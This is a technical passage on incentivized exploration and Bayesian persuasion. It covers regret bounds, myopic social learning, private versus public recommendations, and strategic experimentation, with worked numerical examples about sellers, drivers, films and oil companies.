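At the end of a block, the planner adds the results to its record, computes a new policy with the widest support and runs another block. Each repetition is a *phase*. Mansour and colleagues prove by induction that, by the end of phase *l*, the planner has explored everything that any other incentive-compatible policy could explore by its *l*-th round.

In the first round, neither policy has any record. The planner's policy has the widest possible support, so its first block includes every joint action that the other policy might recommend.

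Suppose the claim holds for the first *l* − 1 rounds. Then the planner has tried every joint action that the other policy could have recommended so far in the true state, so it can reconstruct that policy's history without running it. It makes the policy's random draws, looks up the payoffs of the first recommended joint action, uses them to work out the second recommendation, and continues up to round *l*. The simulated history has the same distribution as a real one.

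The planner's record is thus at least as informative as the other policy's history. By the result in the previous section, a planner with a more informative signal can recommend anything it could recommend with a less informative one. So every joint action the other policy might recommend in round *l* is in the support of the planner's phase-*l* policy, and the planner dedicates a round to it. The simulation requires fixed payoffs, so that one trial of a joint action is enough to learn its payoffs.

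The planner also needs to know when to stop. Mansour and colleagues run as many phases as there are joint actions. Immorlica and colleagues, who use a similar design, justify a similar count on the grounds that each useful phase adds at least one new entry to the record. They argue that once a phase adds nothing, the planner's signal stays the same, so later phases add nothing either.

That count can be too low when there are ties. In the example with R₁ and R₂, there are two actions but the planner needs three phases. If R₁ is 1, the second phase adds nothing to the record. The planner can still get action 2 tried in the third phase, because agents know that if R₁ had been 1/2, the planner would have learned R₂ by then. So what the planner can recommend in one state depends on what it would have learned in the others.

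Stopping exploration too early can lose a lot of reward. If R₂ in the example is instead 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, its mean is still 1/2. After only two phases, the planner has not tried action 2 when R₁ is 1, so it misses a better action with probability 1/8. This lowers the expected reward by 1/8 in every later round.

It is always enough to run as many phases as the number of joint actions times the number of states, because a phase that adds nothing in any state changes nothing for the next one. This makes the exploration stage longer, but its length still doesn't depend on how many agents follow. The original count is enough if the planner can always give agents a strict reason to obey, since the explorable set is then the same in every state.

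### Constant regret with fixed payoffs

After the last phase, the planner solves the linear program once more, using its full record as the signal and maximizing its own reward. It uses the resulting policy in every later round. No incentive-compatible policy can yield a higher reward in any round, because none ever has a more informative record.

Let OPT be the highest average reward per round that any incentive-compatible policy can achieve over any number of rounds. Mansour and colleagues prove that their policy's expected total reward over T rounds is at least

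T · OPT − C,

where C depends on the game and the prior but not on T. All the regret comes from the exploration stage.

In the market, a fully informed organizer can earn the sellers 7 a day on average. A seven-day block earns 6 × 6 + 2 = 38 instead of 49, so the total regret is 11, and it doesn't grow however long the market runs after the block. With the averaged policy and its 28-day block, the total regret would be 48.8.

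Ordinary bandit problems use a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed action in the true state. In a game, the natural counterpart is the joint action with the highest reward, but the planner may be unable to get agents to take it. Suppose two fishermen share a lake. Each earns 3 a day if both hold back and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, he earns nothing and the other earns 4. Each fisherman earns more by fishing hard, whatever the other does, so no incentive-compatible policy ever recommends holding back. Under any such policy, the two together earn 2 a day, which is 4 less than if both held back.

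Regret against the best action can also grow in proportion to T when there is only one agent per round. In the earlier example, the main road is always worth at least 0.6 and the side road is worth 10 one time in twenty, and nobody can persuade a driver to try the side road. If the main road is worth 0.8 on average, regret against the better road is 0.05 × (10 − 0.8) = 0.46 per driver. Regret against OPT is zero, because no other incentive-compatible policy could explore the side road. A policy can therefore have constant regret against OPT and still never discover a very good action.

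### Noisy payoffs

If payoffs are noisy, the planner repeats each block until every joint action in it has had *d* trials, and averages each agent's payoffs. Because only finitely many states are possible, it can then round the averages to the nearest values that some possible state would produce, and continue as if it had observed those values exactly.

Let ζ be the smallest nonzero difference between an agent's expected payoffs from the same joint action in two states. Rounding gives the right answer whenever every average is within ζ/2 of its true value. With payoffs between 0 and 1, *n* agents and |B| joint actions to measure, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that the chance of any mistake is at most β if

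d ≥ (2/ζ²) · ln(2n|B|/β).

Suppose one driver arrives at a time, and each of two roads is quick on either 50 or 70 per cent of trips. Then ζ is 0.2, and 300 trials of each road keep the chance of a mistake below 1 per cent. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes only 761 trials of each road.

This is why regret grows slowly. A planner that settles on the wrong state could incur a loss in each of the T rounds, but if it keeps the chance of a mistake to 1/T, the expected loss from mistakes stays bounded. The number of trials this requires grows only with log T, so Mansour and colleagues obtain regret of order log T. Regret could grow faster in the earlier bandit problems because two actions could be arbitrarily close in quality, whereas here the planner knows the smallest gap it has to detect.

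A recommendation based on a rounded record is occasionally wrong, which slightly lowers what an agent expects to gain by following it. If an obedience constraint holds only with equality, even a small loss violates it. The planner therefore builds its phases from policies that satisfy every constraint with a margin of at least δ, and keeps β small enough that agents still have no reason to disobey.

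The benchmark is therefore the best policy with a margin of δ. Regret against it is logarithmic, with a constant that depends on δ. When exploration depends on agents being exactly indifferent, this benchmark can be much lower than OPT. In the example where R₂ is 2 with probability 1/4, agents who follow recommendations when indifferent can eventually earn an average of 1.06 per round. No policy with a positive margin explores action 2, so the best such policy earns 0.75 per round.

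### Why noise makes logarithmic regret unavoidable

Mansour and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so regret has to grow with log T in some games. This growth does not depend on incentives, and it occurs even when drivers willingly follow recommendations. Suppose the main road is known to be quick on half of all trips, while the side road is quick on 70 per cent of trips with probability 0.6 and on 30 per cent otherwise. The side road's expected share of quick trips is 0.54, so the first driver takes it without persuasion.

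The planner should abandon a bad side road quickly, but this risks abandoning a good one, because a good road can produce the same results. Any particular sequence of results from *n* trips is at least (3/7)ⁿ times as likely on the good road as on the bad one. So if the planner gives up within *n* trips at least half the time when the road is bad, it also does so with probability at least ½ · (3/7)ⁿ when the road is good, and each later driver then loses 0.2.

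With a million drivers and *n* = 8, this means losing about 114 quick trips on average if the road is good. With *n* = 16, the bound falls to about 0.13. Each tenfold increase in the number of drivers requires about 2.7 more trials to keep the loss the same, and every trial of a bad road causes some loss. A planner who could give orders would face the same trade-off. Slivkins traces the logarithmic bound for ordinary bandits to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985.

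### When agents have different tastes

So far, agents in the same role have had the same payoffs in every round. Immorlica and colleagues instead study agents who arrive one at a time, each with a randomly drawn *type*, such as vegan or meat-eater, and ask which actions each type can explore. The answer depends on whether the planner learns the types.

Their example has two equally likely types and two equally likely states. In restaurant terms, a familiar place is worth 3 to one type of diner and 2 to the other, and the state determines which type gets 3. A new place is worth 4 to the type that gets 3 from the familiar one, and nothing to the other type. Before anyone has eaten, both types expect 2.5 from the familiar place and 2 from the new one, so they choose the familiar one.

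If the planner can see the first diner's type, it learns the state from one meal and can start sending suitable diners to the new place. If it never learns the types, it sees payoffs of 3 and 2 equally often in both states, so it can't tell the states apart and nobody ever tries the new place.

More variety among agents can therefore help or hurt. When the planner observes agents' types, adding a new type never shrinks the explorable set, because the planner can treat the existing types as before and may learn something from the new one. But variety can make the planner's observations harder to interpret if types are hidden. In the restaurant example, a single meal would have revealed the state even without a report if there had been only one type.

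It can be enough for the planner to learn a diner's type after the diner has chosen, for example from a survey. The planner guesses each diner's type and sends a *menu*, which names an action for every type. The guessed type gets the recommendation that the planner would have made if it had seen types, and every other type gets its best action given only the prior and that recommendation. If the guess was wrong, the planner discards the round. The planner can still explore everything it could have explored by seeing types, but the exploration stage takes longer by a factor equal to the number of types.

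If agents never reveal their types, Immorlica and colleagues obtain logarithmic regret against the best explorable menu, but agents have to tolerate a small expected loss from following the recommendations.

### What the guarantees cost

The constants in these results can be very large. The market's block has seven rounds because a seller who obeys a recommendation to go to B can lose three times as much as they can gain. If a lone seller in A earned 101 instead of 4, the loss would be 100 times the gain and a block would need 201 rounds. Averaging over all the linear programs reduces each joint action's share further, and the planner may have to repeat the whole process over many phases. Sellke notes that the algorithms in this paper and its predecessor on bandits have regret that is greater by exponentially large factors than that of algorithms without obedience constraints. The faster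 procedures described earlier, exponential exploration and Thompson sampling, are for one agent per round.

The finite list of states is also a substantial assumption. Rounding requires a gap between the possible payoffs, which doesn't exist if a road's share of quick trips can be any number between 0 and 1. A planner could restrict the shares to whole percentages, but this would reduce ζ from 0.2 to 0.01 and raise the number of trials per road from 300 to about 120,000. The guarantee would also hold only if the true share were on the list. Hidden exploration works directly with continuous priors, but only for one agent at a time.

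Computation is the hardest limit in large games. The planner needs the full payoff table, with an entry for every agent, joint action and state, and the running time grows with the size of that table. In the earlier example of twenty drivers choosing between two roads, the published procedure would run for more than a million phases. In each phase, it would solve more than a million linear programs for every record it might have. The procedure shows what a planner could achieve in principle, but it is practical only for small games unless symmetry or some other structure reduces the number of cases.

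## Published histories and public recommendations: what later agents may see

Every scheme for persuading a lone agent has relied on the planner knowing something the agent does not. Many services, such as review sites that show their ratings to everyone, give up this advantage.

Suppose the planner publishes every past action and payoff before each round. Agents can apply Bayes's rule to the same record as the planner, so everyone holds the planner's posterior. The recommendation may still depend on a random draw, but the draw has nothing to do with the state. Hearing it therefore leaves an agent's beliefs about payoffs unchanged. For an agent who is alone in the round and has seen the record *h*,

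E[payoff of *a* − payoff of *b* | *h*, told *a*] = E[payoff of *a* − payoff of *b* | *h*].

Obedience requires the right side to be at least zero for every alternative *b*, which is true only if *a* is already the myopic choice. The planner can therefore choose only among actions that tie for the highest expected reward.

A planner with several agents per round keeps a little more. Let x(a | h) be the probability that it recommends joint action *a* after the record *h*. Since the draw is independent of the state once *h* is known, agent *i*'s obedience constraint becomes

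Σ x(a | h) · E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ; θ) | h] ≥ 0, summed over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ.

This is the definition of a correlated equilibrium in the game where every payoff equals its expected value given *h*. The planner can recommend draws from any such equilibrium, and only from these. Agents know as much as the planner about payoffs, but they don't know what the planner has told the others.

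In the market with two sellers, that is enough for exploration. The organizer's daily draw sends both sellers to square B one day in seven and uses no information about the crowd, so it still works when a public noticeboard shows every past day. The seven-day block with one guaranteed trial fails under these conditions because, if the first day passes without a trial, the second day's sellers put the chance of a trial that day at 1/6, which is too high for them to follow the recommendation. The organizer therefore has to make a fresh draw each morning and can no longer promise a trial by any fixed date.

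### How often myopic learning fails

When agents arrive one at a time and see the full history, each makes the myopic choice. In the earlier uniform example with fixed payoffs, action 2 therefore had only a 1/6 chance of being tried. With noisy payoffs, a run of bad luck on the favourite could push an agent towards the alternative.

In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove that agents try action 2 too rarely. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probability that nobody ever tries it is at least m₁ − m₂, the gap between the prior means, however the two payoffs are related.

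The proof tracks Z, the expected advantage of action 1 over action 2 given the record so far. Z starts at m₁ − m₂. Each new payoff can move it up or down, but its expected value after the move equals its value before. By the optional stopping theorem, Z still has expected value m₁ − m₂ at the stopping point, which is when an agent first chooses action 2 or, if nobody does, the end of the line. At that point, Z is at most 0 if someone has chosen action 2 and at most 1 otherwise, so the probability that nobody tries action 2 is at least m₁ − m₂.

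For the two noisy roads used earlier, with prior means of 2/3 and 1/2, the bound is 1/6, but the actual probability is much higher. The main road's expected share of quick trips falls to 1/2 only if slow trips at some point outnumber quick ones, which happens with probability exactly 1/2. So even if drivers switch as soon as the two roads look equal, half the time no driver tries the side road. In one case out of twelve, the side road is better but no driver tries it. On average, a million drivers lose about 10,400 quick trips from these cases alone.

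Banihashem and colleagues also study agents without priors, who see N₀ early reviews of each action and choose the one with the higher average. If the true gap between the actions is small compared with 1/√N₀, the chance that no agent ever picks the better one is at least of order 1/√N₀. Collecting a hundred times as many early reviews lowers this bound only tenfold. This failure happens when the better action's early reviews come out somewhat low and the other action's average never drops below theirs. Since nobody tries the better action, no new reviews arrive to correct its average.

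Suppose agents are optimistic about little-known actions and add a bonus of √(η/*n*) to the average of an action with *n* reviews. The part of regret that grows in proportion to T then shrinks exponentially as η rises. This holds even if only a small random fraction of agents are optimistic, provided the others' estimates stay within similar margins of the averages. But the proportional part disappears only if η grows with log T, which is far more optimism than one would expect of ordinary customers. Any degree of pessimism gives about the same guarantee of failure as no bias.

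### When publishing everything is harmless

Trials of one action can also provide evidence about another. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when this evidence is enough. In their model, agents have a finite list of possible payoff tables, find the one that best fits the published data, and take the action that is best according to that table.

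The danger is a *decoy*, a false table whose best action is actually inferior but has the same average payoff as in the true table. Suppose the main road is quick on 60 per cent of trips, and drivers know that the side road is quick on either 50 or 80 per cent. The true figure is 80 per cent. If the side road happens to be slow on too many early trips, drivers conclude that the figure is 50 and settle on the main road. More trips along the main road cannot correct this belief, since it is quick on 60 per cent of trips in both tables.

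If the list contains a decoy, agents who start with one observation of each action have a positive probability of taking the decoy's action forever, so regret grows in proportion to T. Without a decoy, regret grows only with log T. For example, drivers who know that the two roads' shares add up to 120 per cent learn about both by driving on either. The bound on the probability of getting stuck can be extremely small, so the result shows when failure is possible but little about how often it happens.

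Problems without decoys are easy for almost any sensible algorithm, but most standard structures have decoys. Myopic learning fails in almost all cases where payoffs are linear in an action's features or vary smoothly between similar actions. The main exception is a varied population. If agents differ enough in their observable characteristics and payoffs are linear in those characteristics, agents with different needs choose different actions out of self-interest, so the published record comes to cover those actions without anyone having to be persuaded to explore.

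Agents who make several decisions have some reason to experiment. A diner with a week in town might try an unknown restaurant on the first night. If payoffs are fixed, and an agent makes two choices and cares only about the better result, the first agent tries both actions, which solves the exploration problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that this solution fails when payoffs are noisy. In its model, each agent sees the full record and makes *m* choices in a row. The agent may skip any of them, and each choice not skipped takes a little effort. The agent may care about the sum of the payoffs, the best, the worst, or any other symmetric measure that never falls when a payoff rises.

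For every *m*, agents still have a positive probability of abandoning the better action after a few trials. If drivers make two trips each and the first two trips down the side road are slow, its expected share of quick trips falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and one more quick trip would raise it only to 2/5. As long as the main road's expected share stays high enough, no driver has a reason to start with the side road. When each driver makes more trips, it takes a longer run of slow trips to put drivers off the side road, and the proven lower bound on the chance of failure falls exponentially with *m*. Nobody yet knows how fast the actual chance falls. Showing agents only the number of reviews and the average rating, instead of the full record, doesn't change this result, because those two figures contain all the information they use.

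### How many people a service can send to an unproven product

The planner is better off keeping the record private, as Che and Hörner assume. In their film example, a service can recommend an unproven film to some of the first day's viewers because its early research may have found that the film is good. Let the film be good with probability p₀, let watching cost *c*, and let the research identify a good film with probability ρ₀. The largest fraction of viewers that the service can enlist without good news is

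(1 − c)ρ₀p₀ / [c(1 − ρ₀p₀) − p₀(1 − ρ₀)].

With c = 2/3, p₀ = 1/2 and ρ₀ = 1/4, a service that has received no good news can still recommend the film to a fifth of its audience.

With these numbers, the service should not use its allowance if the second day's audience is no larger than the first. Each unit of exploration loses 1/3 on the first day through bad films and gains 1/8 through good ones, a net loss of 5/24. The resulting discoveries are worth 1/8 to an equal audience on the second day, so the second day would have to count for at least 5/3 as much as the first to make up the loss.

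In the full model, exploration has more time to produce benefits. Viewers arrive continuously, at one unit of audience per unit of time, called a week here. If the film is good, conclusive good news arrives at rate λ(ρ + α), where α is the fraction of viewers currently exploring and ρ represents the service's own research. A bad film never produces news, so the service's belief *p* that the film is good falls as long as no news arrives.

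Let *g* be the probability that news has arrived by now. Since beliefs must average to the prior, g + (1 − g)p = p₀. A viewer who follows a recommendation gains 1 − c if there has been news and loses c − p on average if there has not. Obedience therefore requires

g(1 − c) ≥ (1 − g) · α · (c − p),

and substituting for *g* gives the service's capacity for unproven recommendations:

α ≤ (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)].

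The formula applies when p₀ is below *c*, so that nobody would watch without a recommendation. At release, p equals p₀ and the capacity is zero, because no news can have arrived yet. The capacity grows as time passes without news. The service becomes more pessimistic, but viewers can't tell that no news has arrived, and they find it increasingly likely that a recommendation is based on real news.

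Exploration should stop when the service's belief falls to

p\* = c · (ρ + r/λ) / (ρ + r/λ + 1 − c),

where *r* is the rate at which the service discounts the future. At this point, one more viewer's expected loss equals the value of discovering a good film slightly sooner. A planner who could give orders would stop at the same belief, but would get there faster by sending everyone from the start.

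Che and Hörner plot the case with c = 2/3, ρ = 1/4, p₀ = 1/2, r = 1/10 and λ = 4/5. The stopping belief is 6/17, or about 0.35. Capacity rises from zero to 10 per cent of viewers after half a week, 20 per cent after one week and 31 per cent after 1.8 weeks, when the service stops exploring. If the service could order viewers to explore, exploration would end after 0.6 weeks.

As in the two-day example, the service needs some source of news besides the viewers it persuades. If ρ is zero, its capacity never rises above zero. Che and Hörner cite the music service Pandora, which pays musicologists to classify songs, as an example of research that makes later recommendations credible. Naive users can serve the same purpose. If some people follow every recommendation, the service can start by recommending the film to everyone. Sceptical viewers will ignore it, but the naive ones will produce the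 news that later persuades the sceptics.

### Recommendations that leave a trail

Suppose the service keeps its findings private but everyone can look up its past recommendations, as with published ratings of books or wine. The policy just described then fails, because the service would recommend the film to everyone if it had good news. When viewers see that it recommended the film to only 20 per cent of them, they can infer that there has been no news. Those who received the recommendation then know they are being asked to explore, and they refuse to watch the film.

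Recommending the film to everyone from a date fixed in advance also fails. Good news could arrive at any moment, so the chance that it arrives at exactly the planned moment is zero. Viewers who see the first recommendation appear at that moment therefore conclude that it was planned and not prompted by good news.

The service therefore has to start its campaign at a random time. Che and Hörner find that the probability of having started by time *t*, if no news has arrived, should be

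F(t) = p₀(1 − c)(1 − e^(−λρt)) / [(1 − p₀)c − p₀(1 − c)e^(−λρt)].

In the plotted case, research initially produces good news at a rate of 0.1 per week, and the campaign starts at a rate of 0.2 per week. Half of the films in the campaign are good. When a first recommendation appears, the film is therefore good with probability (0.1 + 0.1)/0.3 = 2/3, which is just high enough for viewers to watch it.

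After that, the service keeps recommending the film to every viewer, and stops only if its belief falls to p\* without any good news. Until then, viewers' beliefs stay at 2/3, since the recommendation continues whether or not news has arrived. If the campaign has not started after about three weeks, it never does, because research alone has brought the service's belief down to p\*.

F(t) equals the fraction of viewers that the private policy could enlist at time *t* if nobody had explored before then. With private recommendations, each explorer makes news more likely and so helps the service enlist later ones. A public campaign has no explorers before it starts, so its credibility comes only from the service's own research.

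The loss is large in the plotted case. The second column of the table gives the average number of explorers when no news arrives, in units of one week's audience. The third gives the gain in viewers' total discounted payoff relative to publishing every finding, as a share of the gain possible if viewers could be given orders.

| Policy | Explorers without news | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
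| Orders | 0.61 | 100% |
| Private recommendations | 0.31 | 37% |
| Public recommendations | 0.12 | 13% |
| Publishing every finding | 0 | 0% |

With public recommendations, a film that produces no news has only a 31 per cent chance of getting a campaign at all.

The two-day example has no such loss. Instead of recommending the film to a fifth of the first day's viewers, the service can recommend it to all of them with probability 1/5. This changes neither what each viewer believes after a recommendation nor the chance of discovering a good film. The second day's viewers may know what the service recommended on the first, but this does no harm because the service has no more exploring to do and tells them the truth. Public and private policies differ only when exploration has to continue after people have seen earlier recommendations.

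In this model, public recommendations also work almost as well as private ones if viewers cannot see past recommendations. Che and Hörner note that a service that wants to enlist one viewer in seven could divide each short interval into seven parts, choose one at random, and recommend the film to everyone who arrives in it. Viewers who see only the current recommendation cannot tell whether they have arrived in the chosen part or after good news.

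### Agents who stay and watch one another

Agents who remain in the game can benefit from their own discoveries, so they explore even when everything is public. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of oil companies that can drill at an established site or a new one. The established site yields a steady income *s*. The new site yields nothing if it is bad. If it is good, it produces large finds at random times, worth *g* > *s* on average per unit of time. All the companies see who drills where and what they find, so they share a public belief about how likely the new site is to be good. This probability falls until the first find proves that the site is good.

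A company that cared only about the present would leave the new site once the belief fell below *s*/*g*. If N companies acted in their joint interest, they would continue down to

p\*(N) = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],

where μ is the discount rate divided by the rate of finds at a good site. With s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, the present-minded company stops at 1/2, a single far-sighted company at 1/3, and ten cooperating companies at 1/12.

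Ten companies acting separately do no better in this respect than one. Each can learn as much from a rival's find as from its own, without having to drill, so each prefers to let the others do it. In the only symmetric equilibrium in which strategies depend just on the current belief, exploration dwindles to nothing as the belief falls to 1/3, however many companies there are. If the new site is good and they start with a belief of 1/2, they fail to discover this half the time, compared with 9 per cent of the time if they cooperated. Even a company on its own sometimes gives up on a good site if it discounts the future. For agents who discount, Banihashem and colleagues therefore go too far when they write in their 2026 paper that such failures cannot happen among long-lived agents, because each could eventually learn the best action alone.

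Bolton and Harris (1999) found an effect in the opposite direction in a similar game. Payoffs in their game fluctuate continuously, so good results make everyone more hopeful without proving that the site is good. A company may then drill partly to encourage its rivals, because it can learn from their later drilling. Keller and colleagues explain that their own model lacks this *encouragement effect* because a company can make its rivals more willing to drill only by making a find, after which it has nothing left to learn from them. Keller and Rady, in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, let finds occur at a bad site too, but less often, so one find no longer proves that the site is good. The encouragement effect then appears in every equilibrium in which companies base their decisions on the current belief.

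Taking turns also helps. If the companies swap roles only a finite number of times, the last one to drill stops when the belief falls to 1/3, as it would alone. With endless swaps and ever smaller turns, they can gather nearly the efficient amount of information, though too slowly. If a company skips its turn, the belief stays too high for its rivals to start theirs, so the company loses the benefit of their drilling.

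These results also assume that players' strategies depend only on the current belief. Hörner, Klein and Rady, in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, show that when payoffs include a continuously fluctuating part, as in Bolton and Harris's model, efficient equilibria exist if players may also react to past behaviour. Public information therefore need not lead long-lived agents to free ride. Agents who act once and leave cannot use this remedy, since nobody can reward or punish them later.

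### A planner who controls the quality of information

A planner with no private information can still influence what the public learns by controlling how well informed each new agent is. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) study such a planner in *Steering the Herd*. A restaurant is either good or bad, and customers decide one after another whether to go. Each sees what earlier customers chose, but not how they liked the restaurant. Each also receives a private signal that is correct with probability *q*. The planner sets *q* for each customer, with a penalty for departing from a baseline level, and everyone can see the setting. The planner sees neither the restaurant's quality nor the signals, so it shares the customers' public belief.

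Outcomes never enter the public record here, so the agents are not exploring in the earlier sense. They learn only when a customer's choice reveals a private signal, and this learning can stop. Suppose the public belief that the restaurant is good is 0.75 and signals are correct 70 per cent of the time. A customer with a bad signal still thinks the restaurant is probably good, and goes. Others therefore learn nothing from the choice, the belief stays at 0.75, and every later customer goes too. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Raising the precision of the signals to 0.75 is just enough to make the next customer's choice depend on the signal again.

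An *altruistic* planner, which wants customers to choose correctly, has an optimal policy with up to three parts:

- When the public belief is near 1/2, it pays for a perfect signal if the cost is not too high.
- When the belief is firmer, it buys just enough precision to make the next choice informative.
- When the belief is very firm, it spends nothing and accepts the cascade.

A planner that ignored later customers would never use the middle option. If the loss from a wrong choice were 1, the cost of a perfect signal 0.2 and the baseline precision 0.7, it would buy perfect signals for beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8 and do nothing otherwise. The far-sighted planner still invests at beliefs closer to certainty, because an informative choice benefits every later customer.

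A *biased* planner wants every customer to go to the restaurant, whatever its quality, and can sometimes gain by making their signals less precise. With a public belief of 0.6 and a precision of 0.7, customers follow their signals and go 54 per cent of the time. If the planner lowers the precision to just under 0.6, they ignore their signals and all go. They know the planner has reduced the precision, but they have no better information. When the belief is unfavourable but not hopeless, the same planner may pay for more precise signals, because only unexpected good news can then persuade customers to go.

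Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the planner and the customers, who were now deciding whether to buy a car. Another model wrote the messages to the required precision. The customers consistently departed from Bayes's rule, reacting too little to signals that agreed with their beliefs and too strongly to signals that contradicted them, so cascades needed a firmer public belief to start.

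The model planner's choices were within 10 per cent of the calculated optimum at most beliefs. It avoided extreme precisions and reduced its spending gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff, which suits customers whom one contrary signal can still sway. When the car was bad, biased planners lowered the buyers' welfare by 40 to 50 per cent compared with leaving signals at the baseline, both for the model planner and for the calculated policy with perfectly Bayesian buyers. The calculated policy did less well with language-model buyers, whose reactions it did not anticipate. The simulations included no human buyers, so the size of the effect on real customers is unknown.

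## Recommendations that everyone in the round can see

When several agents act in the same round, the planner has two advantages over them. It alone knows what happened in earlier rounds, and it can tell each agent something the others don't see. If the record is published, the planner loses its private knowledge but can still address each agent separately. An announcement that everyone in the round can read leaves that knowledge private but gives all the agents the same message. Two small examples show that the planner can lose either advantage and keep the other.

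### A list that both sellers can read

Suppose the market organizer reads out both sellers' recommendations every morning. A seller who hears "both in B" goes to A instead, where she earns more. Mansour and colleagues point out that a planner with several agents often has to randomize to keep them obedient. The organizer can still randomize, but the sellers hear the result, so both must want to follow whichever pair of recommendations is announced.

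After a message that everyone sees, agents must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are averages over their new shared belief. Before the first trial, the sellers have the same three equilibria as they do without an organizer: the two splits, and the one in which they randomize independently and meet in B with probability 1/16. The organizer can announce one of the three, even choosing it at random, but the chance that both sellers go to B cannot exceed 1/16, compared with 1/7 under private recommendations.

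The trials also become much more expensive. On a day when the sellers toss their own coins, they earn 3.5 together instead of the 6 they would earn from a split, mainly because they often meet in A. Over the average wait of 16 days, they lose 40 in earnings. The private draw costs only 4, because the organizer recommends a split on every day without a trial. Since a trial adds 1 to expected earnings on each later day, the organizer should now attempt one only if more than 40 days remain, up from four.

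By contrast, the organizer loses nothing by making the record public, because the daily draw uses no private knowledge. Visible lists also do no harm after the trial, because going to B together is an equilibrium if a crowd comes, and splitting up is one otherwise.

### Two drivers and an untried route

The reverse can happen when agents don't affect one another. Two drivers arrive together, and neither slows the other down. Route 1 has a payoff of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the planner has seen which. Nobody has tried route 2, which has a payoff of 2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.4. If route 1's payoff is 0, the planner can get route 2 tried by sending both drivers down it, but getting it tried is difficult when route 1's payoff is 1.

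If the record is public, both drivers know that route 1 gives a reward of 1, and both take it, so the chance of a trial is 0. Speaking to the drivers separately doesn't help, because neither cares what the other does.

If the record is private but both drivers hear the same message, the planner can pool the two cases. It recommends route 2 whenever route 1 pays 0, and with probability *q* when route 1 pays 1. A driver who obeys gains 0.4 on average in the former case and loses 0.6 in the latter, so obedience requires

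½ · 0.4 − ½ · q · 0.6 ≥ 0,

which means that *q* is at most 2/3. A more elaborate public message would do no better. Both drivers hold the same belief after any message, and either will try route 2 only if the chance that route 1 pays 1 is at most 0.4. Among all the messages that lead to a trial, route 1 can therefore pay 1 at most two-thirds as often as it pays 0.

With private recommendations, the planner can pick one driver at random when route 1 pays 1 and send only that driver down route 2. The obedience constraint for a driver told to take route 2 is then

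½ · 0.4 − ½ · ½ · 0.6 = 0.05 ≥ 0,

so the driver goes. A driver told to take route 1 knows that it pays 1, and obeys too. The trial is certain.

Under either scheme, each driver is willing to explore in up to two-thirds of the cases in which route 1 has a payoff of 1. A shared message makes both drivers explore in the same cases, so the second driver covers no additional ones. Private recommendations can send them exploring in different cases, so that at least one driver explores in every case.

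The table gives the chance of a trial on any one day in the market example, and the chance of a trial when route 1 has a payoff of 1 in the route example.

| | Private recommendations | Everyone sees the message |
|---|---|---|
| Market, private record | 1/7 | 1/16 |
| Market, public record | 1/7 | 1/16 |
| Two routes, private record | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two routes, public record | 0 | 0 |

### When one message does as well

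Economists call these two ways of informing a group *private persuasion* and *public persuasion*. A planner that can commit to its policy never does worse with private persuasion, as the linear program for games makes clear. With private recommendations, agent *i*'s obedience constraint is a sum over everything the other agents might have been told. With a visible list, the constraint must hold for each joint action *a* separately:

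Σ p(θ, s) · x(a, s) · [uᵢ(a; θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ; θ)] ≥ 0, summed over states and signals only.

Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, uses constraints of this form for agents who do not affect one another. Summing them over the other agents' actions gives the private constraint, so if agents would follow a policy when everyone sees all the recommendations, they would also follow it when each sees only their own.

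Whether private persuasion is strictly better depends on what the planner wants. Suppose payoffs on route 2 were noisy and the planner valued every trial equally. When route 1's payoff is 1, a shared message produces two trials with probability 2/3, or 4/3 on average. Private recommendations can get each driver to explore with probability at most 2/3, so they also produce at most 4/3 trials on average. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) identify this case, with identical agents and an objective that adds up across them, as an exception to the general advantage of private messages.

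A shared message is also enough if the planner needs both drivers on route 2 at once, for example to compare two cars on the same day. The drivers can't explore together more often than either can explore alone, so the limit is again 2/3. In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) prove that when the objective is *supermodular*, meaning that each additional agent who acts is worth more when others act too, the best policy makes favourable recommendations coincide as much as possible. If the agents are identical and do not affect one another, the planner should therefore tell them all the same thing.

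A public message can sometimes get the sender the best possible outcome even when the agents have different preferences. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, describe an election with three voters. A candidate holds position A, B or C with equal probability, and each voter favours a different one. Voting for the candidate is worth 1 to a voter if the candidate holds their favourite position and −1 otherwise, while voting for the opponent is always worth −1/4. If the campaign stays silent, each voter expects −1/3 from voting for the candidate, who gets no votes. If it announces the candidate's position, the candidate gets one vote. But if it announces a position the candidate does *not* hold, chosen at random from the two possibilities, the voters who favour the other two positions each expect 0 from voting for the candidate. Both therefore do so, and the candidate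 always wins.

### How large the gap can be

Exploration usually has diminishing returns, since the planner learns more from the first trial of an action than from the tenth. Private recommendations help the most in this case. Dughmi and Xu give an example with *n* identical agents, which can be restated with drivers. The main road is blocked with probability 1/(*n* + 1). A driver who takes the side road gains 1 if the main road is blocked and loses 1 if it is clear. The planner wants at least one driver on the side road.

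With private recommendations, the planner sends all *n* drivers to the side road when the main road is blocked and one randomly chosen driver when it is clear. A driver told to take the side road thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the main road is blocked, and obeys, so at least one driver always tries the side road. With a public message, identical drivers all do the same thing, and they take the side road only if they think the chance of a blockage is at least 1/2. The planner can therefore get them to try the side road with probability at most 2/(*n* + 1), which is 2 per cent with 99 drivers.

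If agents do not affect one another, the ratio cannot exceed *n*. The planner could publicly announce whatever it would have told the agent most likely to explore, and the chance that at least one of *n* agents explores is at most *n* times that agent's chance.

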